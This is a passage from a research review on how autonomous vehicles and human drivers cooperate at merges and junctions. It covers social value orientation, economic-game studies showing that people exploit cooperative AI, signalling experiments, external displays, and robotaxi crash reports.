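The opposite mistake is to expect no cooperation at all. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied robots moving through crowds. In a complex enough crowd, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause found that this "freezing robot" problem arises because the planner leaves out people's willingness to make room. It has little to do with the predictions for individual people or the uncertainty in them.

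The same can happen at a merge. Suppose the cars on the main road are 15 metres apart and the AV needs a gap of 25 metres. If it assumes that nobody will adjust their speed, it won't find a large enough gap, however accurately it predicts where each car will be. A human driver would probably begin to edge over and expect someone to drop back.

Waiting then makes the merge harder. An AV that accelerates from 20 to 25 metres per second at 2.5 metres per second squared falls 5 metres behind traffic already moving at 25. One that has stopped needs ten seconds to reach that speed and falls 125 metres behind. It therefore needs a much longer gap than the one it turned down, and someone may have to make a much larger sacrifice to let it in.

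In the Chicken game, the AV that merges ahead of an inattentive driver has overestimated the chance that the human will yield, which can cause a collision. The frozen AV has set that chance close to zero, and the resulting standstill is not always safer. In experiments described in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that allowed for it. The cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. This result does not transfer directly to cars, because a driver who fails to brake is far more dangerous to a merging car than a pedestrian who fails to step aside is to a slow robot.

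An altruistic AV on the main road can solve both problems by leaving a gap, as long as the ramp car can recognize that the gap is meant for it. An AV on the ramp can't solve either problem through altruism, because it is the car that needs room.

### When the unknown is the driver's route

Even a perfect estimate of SVO would not show where a driver is going. *Sharing is Caring* (Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) simulates a four-way junction where a central coordinator gives each vehicle a time to enter. The coordinator reserves one path for each AV, which reports the way it will go, but has to reserve the left, right and straight paths for each human driver, who cannot report this. No other vehicle can use any of the reserved paths at that time.

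Vehicles start in the order they arrive, but the coordinator can swap two neighbours in the queue if each driver gains when judged by their own SVO. Suppose the driver behind is selfish and a swap would delay the driver in front by 2 seconds. With an SVO of 45 degrees, the driver in front accepts if the driver behind saves more than 2 seconds. At 30 degrees the saving has to exceed about 3.5 seconds, and at 0 degrees the driver in front never accepts a delay.

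Buckman and colleagues ran 25 simulations of 12 vehicles each. The average wait was 5.25 seconds when vehicles went in strict order of arrival, 4.94 with swaps between selfish vehicles, 4.43 with mixed preferences, and 4.07 when every vehicle was prosocial. Most of the benefit therefore came from vehicles willing to wait for others, although even selfish vehicles gained from swaps that left them no worse off.

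Average waits rose with the number of human drivers, because each one blocked more of the junction than an AV did. Swaps also tended to favour AVs, which needed less space. When every vehicle was prosocial, some human drivers waited longer than they would have if vehicles had crossed in order of arrival, so that AVs could go first. This happened because these drivers were considerate and the coordinator did not know their route.

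The simulation assumes that each human driver's SVO is fixed and known to the coordinator, but that the driver's direction of travel is unknown. On a real road, the direction is generally easier to determine than the SVO. A coordinator that could detect turn signals would often need to reserve only one path for a human driver, even if it knew nothing about that driver's SVO.

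## Economic games: whether people return a machine's cooperation

SVO estimates from recorded driving are based on how people treated other people. A driver who often lets other people in may still refuse to let in an AV. The AV could then estimate that driver's SVO correctly and still wait for a gap the driver never makes.

Karpus and colleagues ran nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States to test whether people treat machines differently from other people. Each participant played one game once with either another participant or an AI, knew which, and could earn a bonus of up to $2. The AI was a simple program that cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

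The researchers considered two explanations for why people might cooperate less with a machine. People may expect it to be selfish and so protect themselves, or they may expect it to be kind and so take advantage of it. A reputation for kindness would reduce the first problem for an altruistic AV but worsen the second. In the first eight experiments, participants also predicted what their partner would do, which helps separate the two explanations.

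The first four experiments used the game *Trust* as well as Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs given earlier for those three. In Trust, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
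|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

### Mistrust or exploitation

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. The clearest evidence for exploitation comes from the second player in Trust, who already knows that the first has cooperated and so has no reason for mistrust. Second players' cooperation rate was 75 per cent with a human and 34 per cent with an AI. First players, who had no chance to exploit anyone, cooperated with the AI about as often as with people.

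In Chicken, participants yielded to an AI less often than to a human, which also counts against mistrust as the explanation. Someone who expects a machine to go should yield to avoid the crash, so mistrust would have made participants yield to the AI more often.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, slightly fewer people expected cooperation from the AI than from a human, so mistrust could explain part of the drop in cooperation. But among those who did expect cooperation, 71 per cent cooperated with a human and only 54 per cent with an AI. If as many people had expected cooperation from the AI as from a human, and behaviour had otherwise stayed the same, cooperation with the AI would have risen from 36 to about 38 per cent, which would leave most of the gap.

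People might also enjoy beating a machine. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator outscores the cooperator but gets 50 points instead of 100. The difference between 86 and 80 per cent was not significant, so there is little sign that people would give up points to beat an AI.

The evidence is much stronger for Trust than for the other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the differences in cooperation were significant only because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a drop in cooperation but not a rise. With two-sided tests, both differences would have narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold.

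Four further experiments repeated Trust and Chicken with 636 people and described the AI differently. Some participants learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and others heard nothing about how it reasoned. People still exploited the AI in Trust, but in Chicken more of them cooperated with it than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to a general increase in caution and goodwill, which they consider plausible because the experiments took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. USC's *Human fondness, faith in machines grows during pandemic* describes compatible research in which people affected by the pandemic showed more goodwill towards human-like machines. Even with this explanation, the finding is least secure for Chicken, the game that most resembles a merge.

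LMU Munich's announcement of the study, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), claims that drivers who make way for other people would refuse to do so for an AV. The experiments don't support that, since 56 per cent of participants yielded to the AI in the first Chicken experiment, compared with 69 per cent who yielded to a human.

### Kindness and guilt

The first player's cooperation in Trust may not look like kindness, because a first player who expects 70 points back also gains from it. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game called *Reciprocity* for the ninth experiment, with 326 participants. The first player can stop or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can then take a safe payoff or pass the decision back, which risks that payoff with no chance of earning more. If the decision comes back, the first player chooses between two stars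 each and four stars for themselves. Each star is worth 50 cents.

When the second player had been kind, 43 per cent of first players split the stars evenly with a human, but only 22 per cent did so with an AI. Yet 91 per cent of those playing with an AI had passed at the start, which makes sense only if they expected it to be kind. More than half of the participants also exploited a kind human, so playing with an AI increased a behaviour that was already common.

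Participants who exploited a kind AI reported feeling significantly less guilty than those who exploited a kind human. In a later analysis of the American results from Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma, average guilt was low in both cases, at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. These averages cover only people who exploited their partner, and participants reported their feelings only after the game, so the figures don't show how many others cooperated to avoid feeling guilty.

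Karpus and colleagues suggest another reason why people may feel they owe a machine nothing. A person who cooperates gives up something they could have taken, so others may feel they should make a similar sacrifice. A machine that cooperates may seem only to be following its programming. They offer this as a theory for future experiments, but it would be a problem for altruistic AVs, which make room for others because their designers gave weight to other people's welfare. A driver might appreciate the gap and still see no reason to return the favour.

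In the LMU announcement, Karpus asks whether a polite AV that nobody lets out of a side road should become more aggressive. A selfish AV would also need someone to let it out, so altruism does not cause this problem. But an AV that makes room for others and gets nothing in return may have a worse trip overall, which its passengers could reasonably resent.

### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared how 600 people in Japan and 604 people from the American experiments played Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers translated the original instructions and kept the same payoffs in points.

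| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people in Japan would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less than Americans, but they found no significant effect. This partly fails to replicate the 2021 result, so a city's drivers may treat AVs differently from the American participants.

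The results suggest that Japanese participants exploited the AI less than Americans did, but they don't establish that exploitation was "absent in Japan", as the abstract claims. The difference between the countries was significant in Trust (p = 0.006) but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Japanese second players in Trust still cooperated 10 percentage points less with the AI than with a human, and the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

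The Japanese experiments took place between June and August 2021, during the pandemic, while the American ones appear to have taken place before it. If the pandemic made people more cooperative towards machines, it could have exaggerated the difference between the countries. It probably does not explain the whole difference, because Americans who played Trust during the pandemic still exploited the AI.

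Japanese participants who exploited the AI also felt guiltier about it than Americans did, with average guilt scores of 2.5 and 0.7, and they felt about as guilty about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a human. Karpus and colleagues think this guilt may explain why Japanese participants exploited the AI less, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. They also suggest other explanations, such as a greater concern for reputation or a tendency to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's earnings.

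An earlier experiment, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), makes the contrast between Japan and the United States less clear. It also studied people in both countries, and found that participants cooperated less with machines because they saw machines as "them" and not "us". A virtual face whose ethnicity matched the participant's culture reduced this bias in both countries, which suggests that the bias existed in Japan as well. Participants cooperated as much with a machine that showed joy after mutual cooperation as they did with humans. Karpus and colleagues (2021) also found that people cooperate less with machines, but disagreed about why. They argued that people do not treat AI like an ordinary out-group, because people usually expect less cooperation from outsiders and their participants did not expect less from the AI.

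Later research has often started from the gap and examined what changes it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, propose overcoming it with AI agents that are fair, but not perfectly so. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled by gender and as human or AI. These studies concern how an agent behaves or appears, which AV designers can change more easily than a country's attitude to machines.

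Cooperation between people is common around the world. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports that about two thirds of 101,123 people in 125 countries cooperated in a two-player experiment for money. Their choices depended on what they expected of others, on their preferences and on what they believed people ought to do. The American results in Trust suggest that people can expect as much cooperation from a machine as from a person but feel less obliged to return it.

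### When the machine has a passenger

In most of the 2021 experiments, the AI had no passenger and, as far as participants knew, earned nothing for anyone. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then tested how much this information matters with 1,198 people in the United States, who repeatedly chose between two ways of splitting money with a partner, one more favourable to themselves.

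| Partner, and who received the partner's money | Sharing rate |
|---|---|
| A fellow human | 29.9% |
| A machine, with the money going to an uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| A machine, with the money going to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about the money | 14.5% |
| A machine that kept the money | 13.4% |
| A machine, with the money going to nobody | 9.4% |

Naming a human beneficiary closed about 60 per cent of the gap between machines and humans found when participants had no information. People will therefore probably treat an AV with a visible passenger better than participants treated the AI in the first American experiments, though perhaps not as well as they treat a human driver. They may treat an empty robotaxi on its way to a pick-up worse, even if someone is waiting for it.

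People may also be unable or unwilling to notice who benefits. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude from a follow-up survey that people told nothing about a machine's earnings form self-serving beliefs about them. A driver who wants to push in front of an AV could likewise decide that it is probably empty. Participants in the 2021 study who knew that the AI earned money for an institution still exploited it in the Trust game, so knowing that a company loses time may not restrain drivers much.

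### People who set a machine in advance

Researchers have also used economic games to test how people behave when a machine acts for them. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), participants who programmed an AV in advance cooperated more than participants who made the same decisions directly. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), a total of 1,225 volunteers took part, and the result surprised Gratch. Earlier work on people who act through human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect more selfishness.

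Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes a decision about air conditioning, which participants could turn on for their own comfort or leave off for the sake of the environment. The first experiment found that programming increased cooperation and that participants' social values did not change the size of the effect. If this also holds for driving, both selfish and considerate owners would choose a more altruistic setting beforehand than they would at the merge.

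The second experiment suggested that this happens because people who program a vehicle in advance pay less attention to the immediate reward. Someone choosing an air-conditioning setting at home, for example, is more likely to think about everyone affected than someone sitting in a hot car. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, the effect persisted in later experiments when participants could change their minds at any time, and regardless of whether others cooperated or competed. This is modest evidence that owners would not immediately switch off an altruistic setting when other people behaved selfishly. But nobody in these experiments sat in a car while another driver pushed in ahead, and seeing that kind of loss could make owners focus on immediate rewards again.

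*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a study with Chinese participants, also found more cooperation when people programmed the vehicle in advance. In another condition, the system made an initial decision that participants could change. Participants cooperated more often when more of the system's initial decisions were cooperative.

Whoever chooses an AV's default setting may therefore influence even owners who can change it. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies release, de Melo expects governments, manufacturers and the people who control the vehicles to share the decision, with competing interests. The experiments support letting owners choose before a trip instead of during a merge, but they do not show what a manufacturer would choose. A company that sells cars on comfort and short journey times has a commercial reason to favour its own passengers,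 even when the choice is programmed in advance.

Together, the two lines of research suggest that people may set their own AV to be more generous than they would be at the wheel, while the drivers it meets are less generous to it than they would be to a person. The AV's altruism can still help those drivers, but the case for it would have to rest on benefits that do not depend on them returning it.

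### From points to roads

Participants who exploited an AI risked losing a small bonus at most. In the Chicken experiment, going earned 69 points on average against a partner who yields 69 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 for yielding. If a crash had taken away 1,000 points, going would have lost about 241 points on average. In the 2021 paper, 27 of the 64 participants who expected their partner to go went anyway, which shows how little they feared the bad outcome. Some were probably unsure of their prediction, but few drivers would take that chance with a real car.

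Once a driver sees an AV give way, fear of a crash does less to deter the driver from exploiting it. To illustrate the Prisoner's Dilemma, Karpus and colleagues describe two cars that meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. Both can pass if both slow down, but a driver who expects the other to slow may push through. If the oncoming driver sees the AV slow first, they face much the same choice as the second player in Trust, the game in which Americans exploited the AI most. An AV can limit this exploitation by slowing gradually and keeping some of the road until the other car slows too.

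The games also have no traffic law. A driver who takes an AV's right of way breaks the law and may be fined, but refusing to let an AV merge is usually legal. The results therefore apply best to courtesies that the law leaves to drivers. Participants had time to read instructions and pass a comprehension test, whereas a driver with two seconds to react may treat an AV like any other car out of habit.

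For these results to carry over to the road, drivers also have to recognise the AV, because participants always knew whether their partner was an AI. If drivers recognised an AV only half the time and otherwise behaved like the American second players in Trust, about 55 per cent would return its cooperation instead of 34. Karpus and colleagues cite repeated games in which algorithms could win people's cooperation only while people believed they were playing with a human. They consider whether designers should disguise AI agents, but warn that people who are unsure what they are dealing with might start to exploit humans as well. On a road full of unmarked AVs, people could therefore exploit considerate human drivers too.

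Most of these differences suggest that the games overstate how often drivers would exploit an AV, but two others suggest that the games understate it. First, the AI in the games cooperated only as often as people do, and nobody told participants that it would always cooperate. Second, each participant met it only once. Drivers who meet the same company's AVs every day could learn that the vehicles always stop, which would remove the uncertainty and much of the fear of a crash. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicising AI as benevolent by default could make exploitation easier, but their experiments did not test how people treat a machine they know will always cooperate.

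## Driving experiments: what changes when drivers can send a signal

Drivers communicate explicitly with indicators, horns, headlights and hand gestures, and implicitly with the speed and position of the car. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) watched 701 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. No driver sounded the horn, two flashed their headlights, and about 4 per cent made a hand gesture. Drivers mostly communicated by braking or not braking. About half of the pedestrians who answered a questionnaire in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver when deciding to cross.

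These roads had speed limits of about 50 km/h. Lee and colleagues expect more gestures at low speeds and in deadlocks, where each side is waiting for the other, so gestures may be more common when drivers merge in a traffic jam than they were on these roads.

Drivers also rely mainly on movement when they deal with one another. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* reviews 15 recent papers. In one of them, a 2025 study by Felbel and colleagues, drivers on German motorways described lane changes aloud. Explicit signals such as indicators made up only 13 per cent of the communication they described, while the cars' movements made up 42 per cent and the context, such as the spacing between vehicles, made up 45 per cent. Other papers in the review found that explicit signals become more common as two road users get closer, which leaves an AV little time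 to use them.

### Intent and preference

The claim that human drivers "cannot signal" is therefore too broad. A driver can signal an intention to yield at a particular merge, usually by slowing down, and an AV's sensors can measure that well. But no indicator or gesture conveys how much the driver cares about other people. A wave applies to only one encounter, and even a selfish driver may wave someone in when stuck in a queue, since they lose nothing by it.

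Even if manufacturers built a way for drivers to signal their SVO, it might not help much, because drivers would have a reason to lie unless the AV yielded to everyone. In the first Chicken game, an AV with little altruism yields if it predicts the driver will go, and goes if it predicts the driver will yield. A considerate driver could therefore get 100 points instead of 20 by claiming to be selfish.

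A message about intent is easier to believe. If a driver signals "go ahead" and the AV goes, the driver gets 20 points by yielding and 0 by going, so even a selfish driver should keep the promise. A driver who plans to go first has no reason to send the message.

### Two messages and ten rounds

Shirado and colleagues tested such a channel with 150 pairs of people recruited online in the United States. Each person used an onboard camera to drive a toy-sized robot car along a real miniature road while their partner drove towards them from the other end. Each pair played ten rounds. In every round, a driver's bonus started at $1.50 and shrank until they reached the goal. A car that left the road to let the other pass slowed by 75 per cent. Drivers who crashed or took longer than 30 seconds earned nothing for that round.

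In the main experiment, 120 pairs drove with no assistance, automatic braking, automatic steering or both. Both cars in a pair had the same equipment, and both drivers knew it. Automatic braking stopped the car once at a fixed distance from an obstacle, and the driver then had to decide what to do. Automatic steering swerved off the road at the last moment. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which the other driver could see only while facing the sender's car.

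Shirado and colleagues counted a round as turn-taking if it belonged to a sequence in which the drivers alternated in giving way.

| Assistance | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages | How often drivers who could send a message did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

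When drivers had no assistance and could not send messages, one gave way and the other went in 34.6 per cent of rounds, and the cars crashed in 10.7 per cent. In the remaining 54.7 per cent, both drivers swerved and lost time. Better communication could have prevented much of that lost time.

Messages raised turn-taking significantly across the experiment, but each cell of the table represents only 15 pairs. The 24.7 per cent figure is 37 rounds, which four pairs could have produced by taking turns in almost every round. The result is good evidence that messages help some pairs get into the habit of reciprocating, but weaker evidence of how many pairs would.

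Turn-taking requires one driver to give way and the other to return the favour in the next round. The first step was more likely when the driver swerved slowly and from a distance, which gave the other time to notice. Messages helped mainly with the second step. "Go ahead" states an intention and "Thank you" acknowledges a favour, but every pair of drivers had either both messages or neither, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered.

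Automatic braking probably helped with the first step by slowing the cars and giving drivers time to coordinate. It raised one-sided yielding from 34.6 to 48.6 per cent when drivers had no messages, although it did not significantly reduce crashes.

### Why automatic steering ended turn-taking

Automatic steering cut one-sided yielding from 34.6 to 4.7 per cent in pairs without messages. The payoffs explain most of this drop. With the payoffs used earlier for this game (100 for free passage, minus 20 for giving way), a driver facing someone who will not yield gets 80 by swerving and 0 by crashing. If automatic steering prevents the crash but deducts 15, a driver who goes gets 85 when the other driver also goes and 100 when the other swerves. Swerving by hand gets 80 in both cases, so a selfish driver no longer has a reason to give way.

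Shirado and colleagues call the new game a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the label doesn't quite fit, because drivers earn 85 each when both go and only 80 each when both swerve. There is a dilemma only because taking turns would earn each driver more, 90 on average.

Altruism can give drivers a reason to yield even when they no longer fear a crash. In this example, a driver who yields to someone who is certain to go loses 5 while the other gains 15, so anyone who weights the other's payoff more than a third as heavily as their own (a social value orientation above about 18 degrees) should yield. The same would apply to an altruistic AV that can always avoid a crash.

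Payoffs do not fully explain how drivers behaved, however. When the cars had both automatic braking and automatic steering, they stopped before steering themselves slowly off the road, so leaving it to the machine lowered a driver's payoff more than swerving by hand. Taking turns was again the most profitable pattern. Without messages, drivers gave way about as often as they did with automatic braking alone, but turn-taking stayed at 5.3 per cent even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic steering stops people from seeing the encounter as a problem they share.

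Despite the loss of turn-taking, pairs with messages earned more with automatic steering, averaging $0.654 per round compared with $0.558 without assistance. The pairs with automatic steering also earned more than those who took turns successfully, because they drove faster and did not have to negotiate. But drivers were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, and earning more did not increase their satisfaction with their partner. Automatic steering was an improvement if efficiency is all that matters, so the case against it depends on courtesy having value of its own.

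### What happened to the drivers' preferences

The researchers also calculated an SVO angle for each driver from how the car moved. Drivers were within 2.5 degrees of purely selfish 13.6 per cent of the time without assistance and 79.3 per cent of the time with automatic steering. Since the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, the two groups should have started with similar preferences.

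Shirado and colleagues interpret this as a change in people's SVO, but it may instead result from how they measured SVO. Their calculation did not count help to the other person when the machine did the swerving, so drivers who relied on the machine scored close to 0 degrees partly by definition. Estimating SVO from motion can also mislead more generally, because a change of equipment can make a considerate person look selfish.

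In another experiment with 30 pairs, all of whom could send messages, automatic steering switched on or off after the fifth round. When it switched on, drivers quickly stopped giving way. When it switched off, one-sided yielding did not rise significantly in the last five rounds, even though a crash was possible again. This suggests that the assistance still affects drivers after it is switched off, but five rounds are too few to distinguish a lasting change in norms from a habit that fades slowly.

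Both drivers in every pair were human, so the study tests driver assistance rather than an altruistic AV. Participants also met the same partner ten times, which would not happen in a motorway merge. A closer test would replace one driver with an AV that gives way and sends the messages itself. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) uses a simulator experiment that researchers could adapt for this. Participants met three styles of AV at a four-way junction with yield signs, and the AV matched their speed so that both vehicles arrived at about the same time.

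### When drivers know that the other car is an AV

Several researchers have tested whether drivers treat a vehicle differently when they believe it is an AV. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports the Dutch field test with 18 participants discussed earlier under exploitation. The same professional drove the same car in both conditions. To make it look like an AV in one of them, the researchers added a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the steering wheel.

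Participants said they would pull out into significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposed AV. For safety, they did not pull out but sat in their own car and lowered a hand when they thought it was no longer safe to go. They did overtake the vehicle, and they moved back in significantly closer to it when it looked like an AV. Telling participants good things about how the AV behaved led to closer interactions and more trust.

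Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, found no such effect in a simulator. Thirty people made 3,438 decisions about whether to overtake a slow car while another vehicle approached. In one session they believed the oncoming vehicle was an AV, and in the other they believed the experimenter was driving it, because he sat beside them pretending to use a second simulator. The vehicle followed the same program in both sessions, and participants overtook about equally often (p = 0.29).

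Mohammad and colleagues point out that studies that found an effect, including the one by Soni and colleagues, had told participants what to expect of AVs, while studies that gave no such information often found no effect. If this is right, the label matters less than what people believe about AVs. People may also be less willing to take chances when overtaking than at a junction, because a misjudgement can end in a head-on collision.

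Studies for GATEway, a British AV project, also gave mixed results. A pilot study by TRL, a transport research organisation, found that most drivers judged the gap's size and safety, although a few felt more confident about pulling out in front of an AV. Thornton (2017), also for GATEway, reported that drivers accepted smaller gaps at junctions when traffic contained more AVs, but did not necessarily cut in front of the AVs more readily. This pattern would not result from drivers exploiting particular AVs.

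Averages may also hide opposite reactions. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90 per cent of participants drove significantly differently among AVs, but not in the same way. Mohammad and colleagues also found large individual differences, although the average effect was nil. In a web-based experiment with 36 drivers, *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) found that aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious around AVs than around HVs and were more likely to behave aggressively. Drivers may therefore be aggressive towards AVs because they are uncomfortable, as well as because they want to exploit them.

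Data from public roads do not settle the question. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* found that the median gap was 1.99 metres smaller when drivers cut in front of Waymo's AV than in front of a human-driven vehicle, but it also reports that the AV's habit of keeping a larger distance may have made this possible.

How the AV drives may matter more than its label. Lee and Domeyer describe a 2025 simulator study by Pan and Shi in which people kept a greater distance from AVs that drove more aggressively. People might therefore leave an altruistic AV less room.

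### Displays that announce that an AV will yield

An AV can open a gap that nobody uses because the other driver does not realise what it is doing. Engineers have therefore designed lights and screens, known as external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), to show people outside what the AV is about to do. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested a band of cyan light that pulsed when the AV was yielding. Forty people aged 21 to 30 took part in virtual reality as drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and nobody told them what the light meant.

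The drivers had to turn left at a junction where German priority rules produced a deadlock. The driver had to wait for a car on the right, that car for an oncoming AV, and the AV for the driver. The AV always gave way. The drivers entered the junction after an average of 13.79 seconds with the light and 15.05 seconds without it. Across all three roles, the light also raised perceived safety from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, and trust from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5.

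A saving of 1.26 seconds is useful but small, and not everyone benefited. Cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer with the light, and pedestrians' waiting time before crossing did not change significantly. The light was also always accurate. Lee and Domeyer describe an experiment by Lau and colleagues in which a display sometimes indicated that an AV was yielding when it was not. Three of 31 pedestrians then crossed unsafely, while none did when the AV had no display.

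The timing of the signal also matters. In a Japanese simulator study by Gwak and colleagues, which Lee and Domeyer also review, drivers met a line of automated trucks at a motorway merge. A display showing that the trucks were automated led to more abrupt lane changes and other risky behaviour when it appeared at the start of the merge. When it appeared 300 metres earlier, drivers found the merging truck easier to avoid, and safety did not decrease.

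An AV could instead signal with its movement, but a brief change of speed may not be enough. In the experiment by Mohammad and colleagues, the oncoming vehicle sometimes braked for two seconds and then returned to its original speed, to encourage participants to overtake. Even hard braking had no detectable effect. Lee and Domeyer suggest that participants may not have been able to see the braking in the simulator, because the vehicle started at least 240 metres away. To let a ramp driver merge, an AV should probably slow down early and keep the gap open.

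The International Organization for Standardization has published guidance on displays but takes no position on whether AVs need them. According to Lee and Domeyer, it recommends that a display match the vehicle's movement, use no more than three messages and give no advice, because an AV cannot take account of everything around the person it is advising. An AV that displayed "Go ahead", a message drivers in the robot-car experiment could send each other, would be giving advice against this guidance. The driver might obey and pull out in front of a motorcycle that the AV had not detected. "I am stopping" would be safer because it describes only what the AV is doing.

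The risk that drivers will exploit AVs they can recognise applies mainly to permanent labels. A light that comes on once the AV is already slowing adds little to what a selfish driver can see from the braking. Colley and colleagues fitted their AV with both the pulsing band and a windscreen light that marked the vehicle as automated. A manufacturer worried about exploitation could keep the band and leave out the windscreen light.

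## Robotaxis on public roads: cooperation that did not come and caution that was exploited

A wrong guess about whether another driver would yield led to a crash in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016. One of Google's self-driving cars and the human supervising it both expected a bus to slow down. (Google's self-driving project later became Waymo.)

### The bus in Mountain View

The car was heading east on El Camino Real, which has three lanes in each direction, to turn right at Castro Street. Some of the road's right-hand lanes are wide enough for two lines of traffic. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the project's own account, the cars had recently begun keeping to the right edge of such lanes before a turn. A turning car often has to wait for pedestrians, and keeping to the edge lets other drivers pass.

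*Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the report filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. At a red light, Google's car moved to the right side of the lane to pass vehicles waiting to go straight. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, so it stopped. When the light turned green, the traffic on its left moved off. After a few cars had passed, Google's car began to steer back towards the centre of the lane while a bus approached from behind. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror and believed it would slow or stop. About three seconds later, the car hit the side of the bus. The car was moving at less than 2 mph (3 km/h) and the bus at about 15 mph (24 km/h).

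The software had detected the bus but predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead. Google supposed that the bus driver expected the car to stay put. As in the game of Chicken, both sides went because each expected the other to yield. No one was injured, but KQED reported that the passengers had to leave the bus and that a truck towed the car away.

At those speeds, the bus covered about 20 metres in three seconds and the car less than 3 metres. The car hit the side of the bus, so the front had already passed, and by then it was clear that the bus was not yielding. A car moving at 2 mph can stop within about 10 centimetres once it brakes firmly. The car could therefore have avoided the crash, despite its wrong prediction, if it had kept checking that prediction against what the bus was doing. Google's account does not explain why the car kept moving.

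Google accepted some responsibility, replayed the crash and thousands of variations in a simulator, and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This approach doesn't require estimating the driver's SVO. It may also be more reliable than an SVO estimate, because a considerate bus driver may choose not to brake for a car, to protect standing passengers.

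An altruistic AV might have avoided this crash without a better prediction. Suppose slowing down would delay each of 15 people on the bus by 4 seconds, or 60 seconds in total, while waiting would delay the AV's one occupant by 5 seconds. If the AV gave each person on the bus only a tenth of the weight it gave its own occupant, it would count the bus's delay as 6 seconds and wait, even if it was sure that the bus would yield. If the next vehicle were a car with one person in it, the same AV would try to go first and would again have to predict whether the driver would yield.

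The car needed someone to let it in partly because it had kept to the right edge of the lane. This position was meant to help other drivers, though it also let the car get past the waiting traffic. An AV that makes room for others can end up somewhere it cannot leave without their help.

### Later crashes that followed a wrong prediction

Robotaxi companies have described similar failures in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) covers a crash during a left turn by one of its robotaxis. Cruise filed another report after one of its vehicles hit a bus in 2023. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers a crash in Las Vegas involving one of its robotaxis, which was empty.

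| Crash | What the AV predicted | What the other vehicle did | What the AV did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2016 | A bus behind it would yield | Kept going | Moved out and hit the side of the bus |
| Cruise, June 2022 | An oncoming car would turn right, into the AV's path | Went straight on | Braked in the junction, where the car hit it |
| Cruise, March 2023 | A bus ahead would keep moving | Slowed down | Braked too late and hit the back of the bus |
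| Zoox, April 2025 | A car coming out of a driveway would enter its lane | Stopped | Slowed and steered right, and the two collided |

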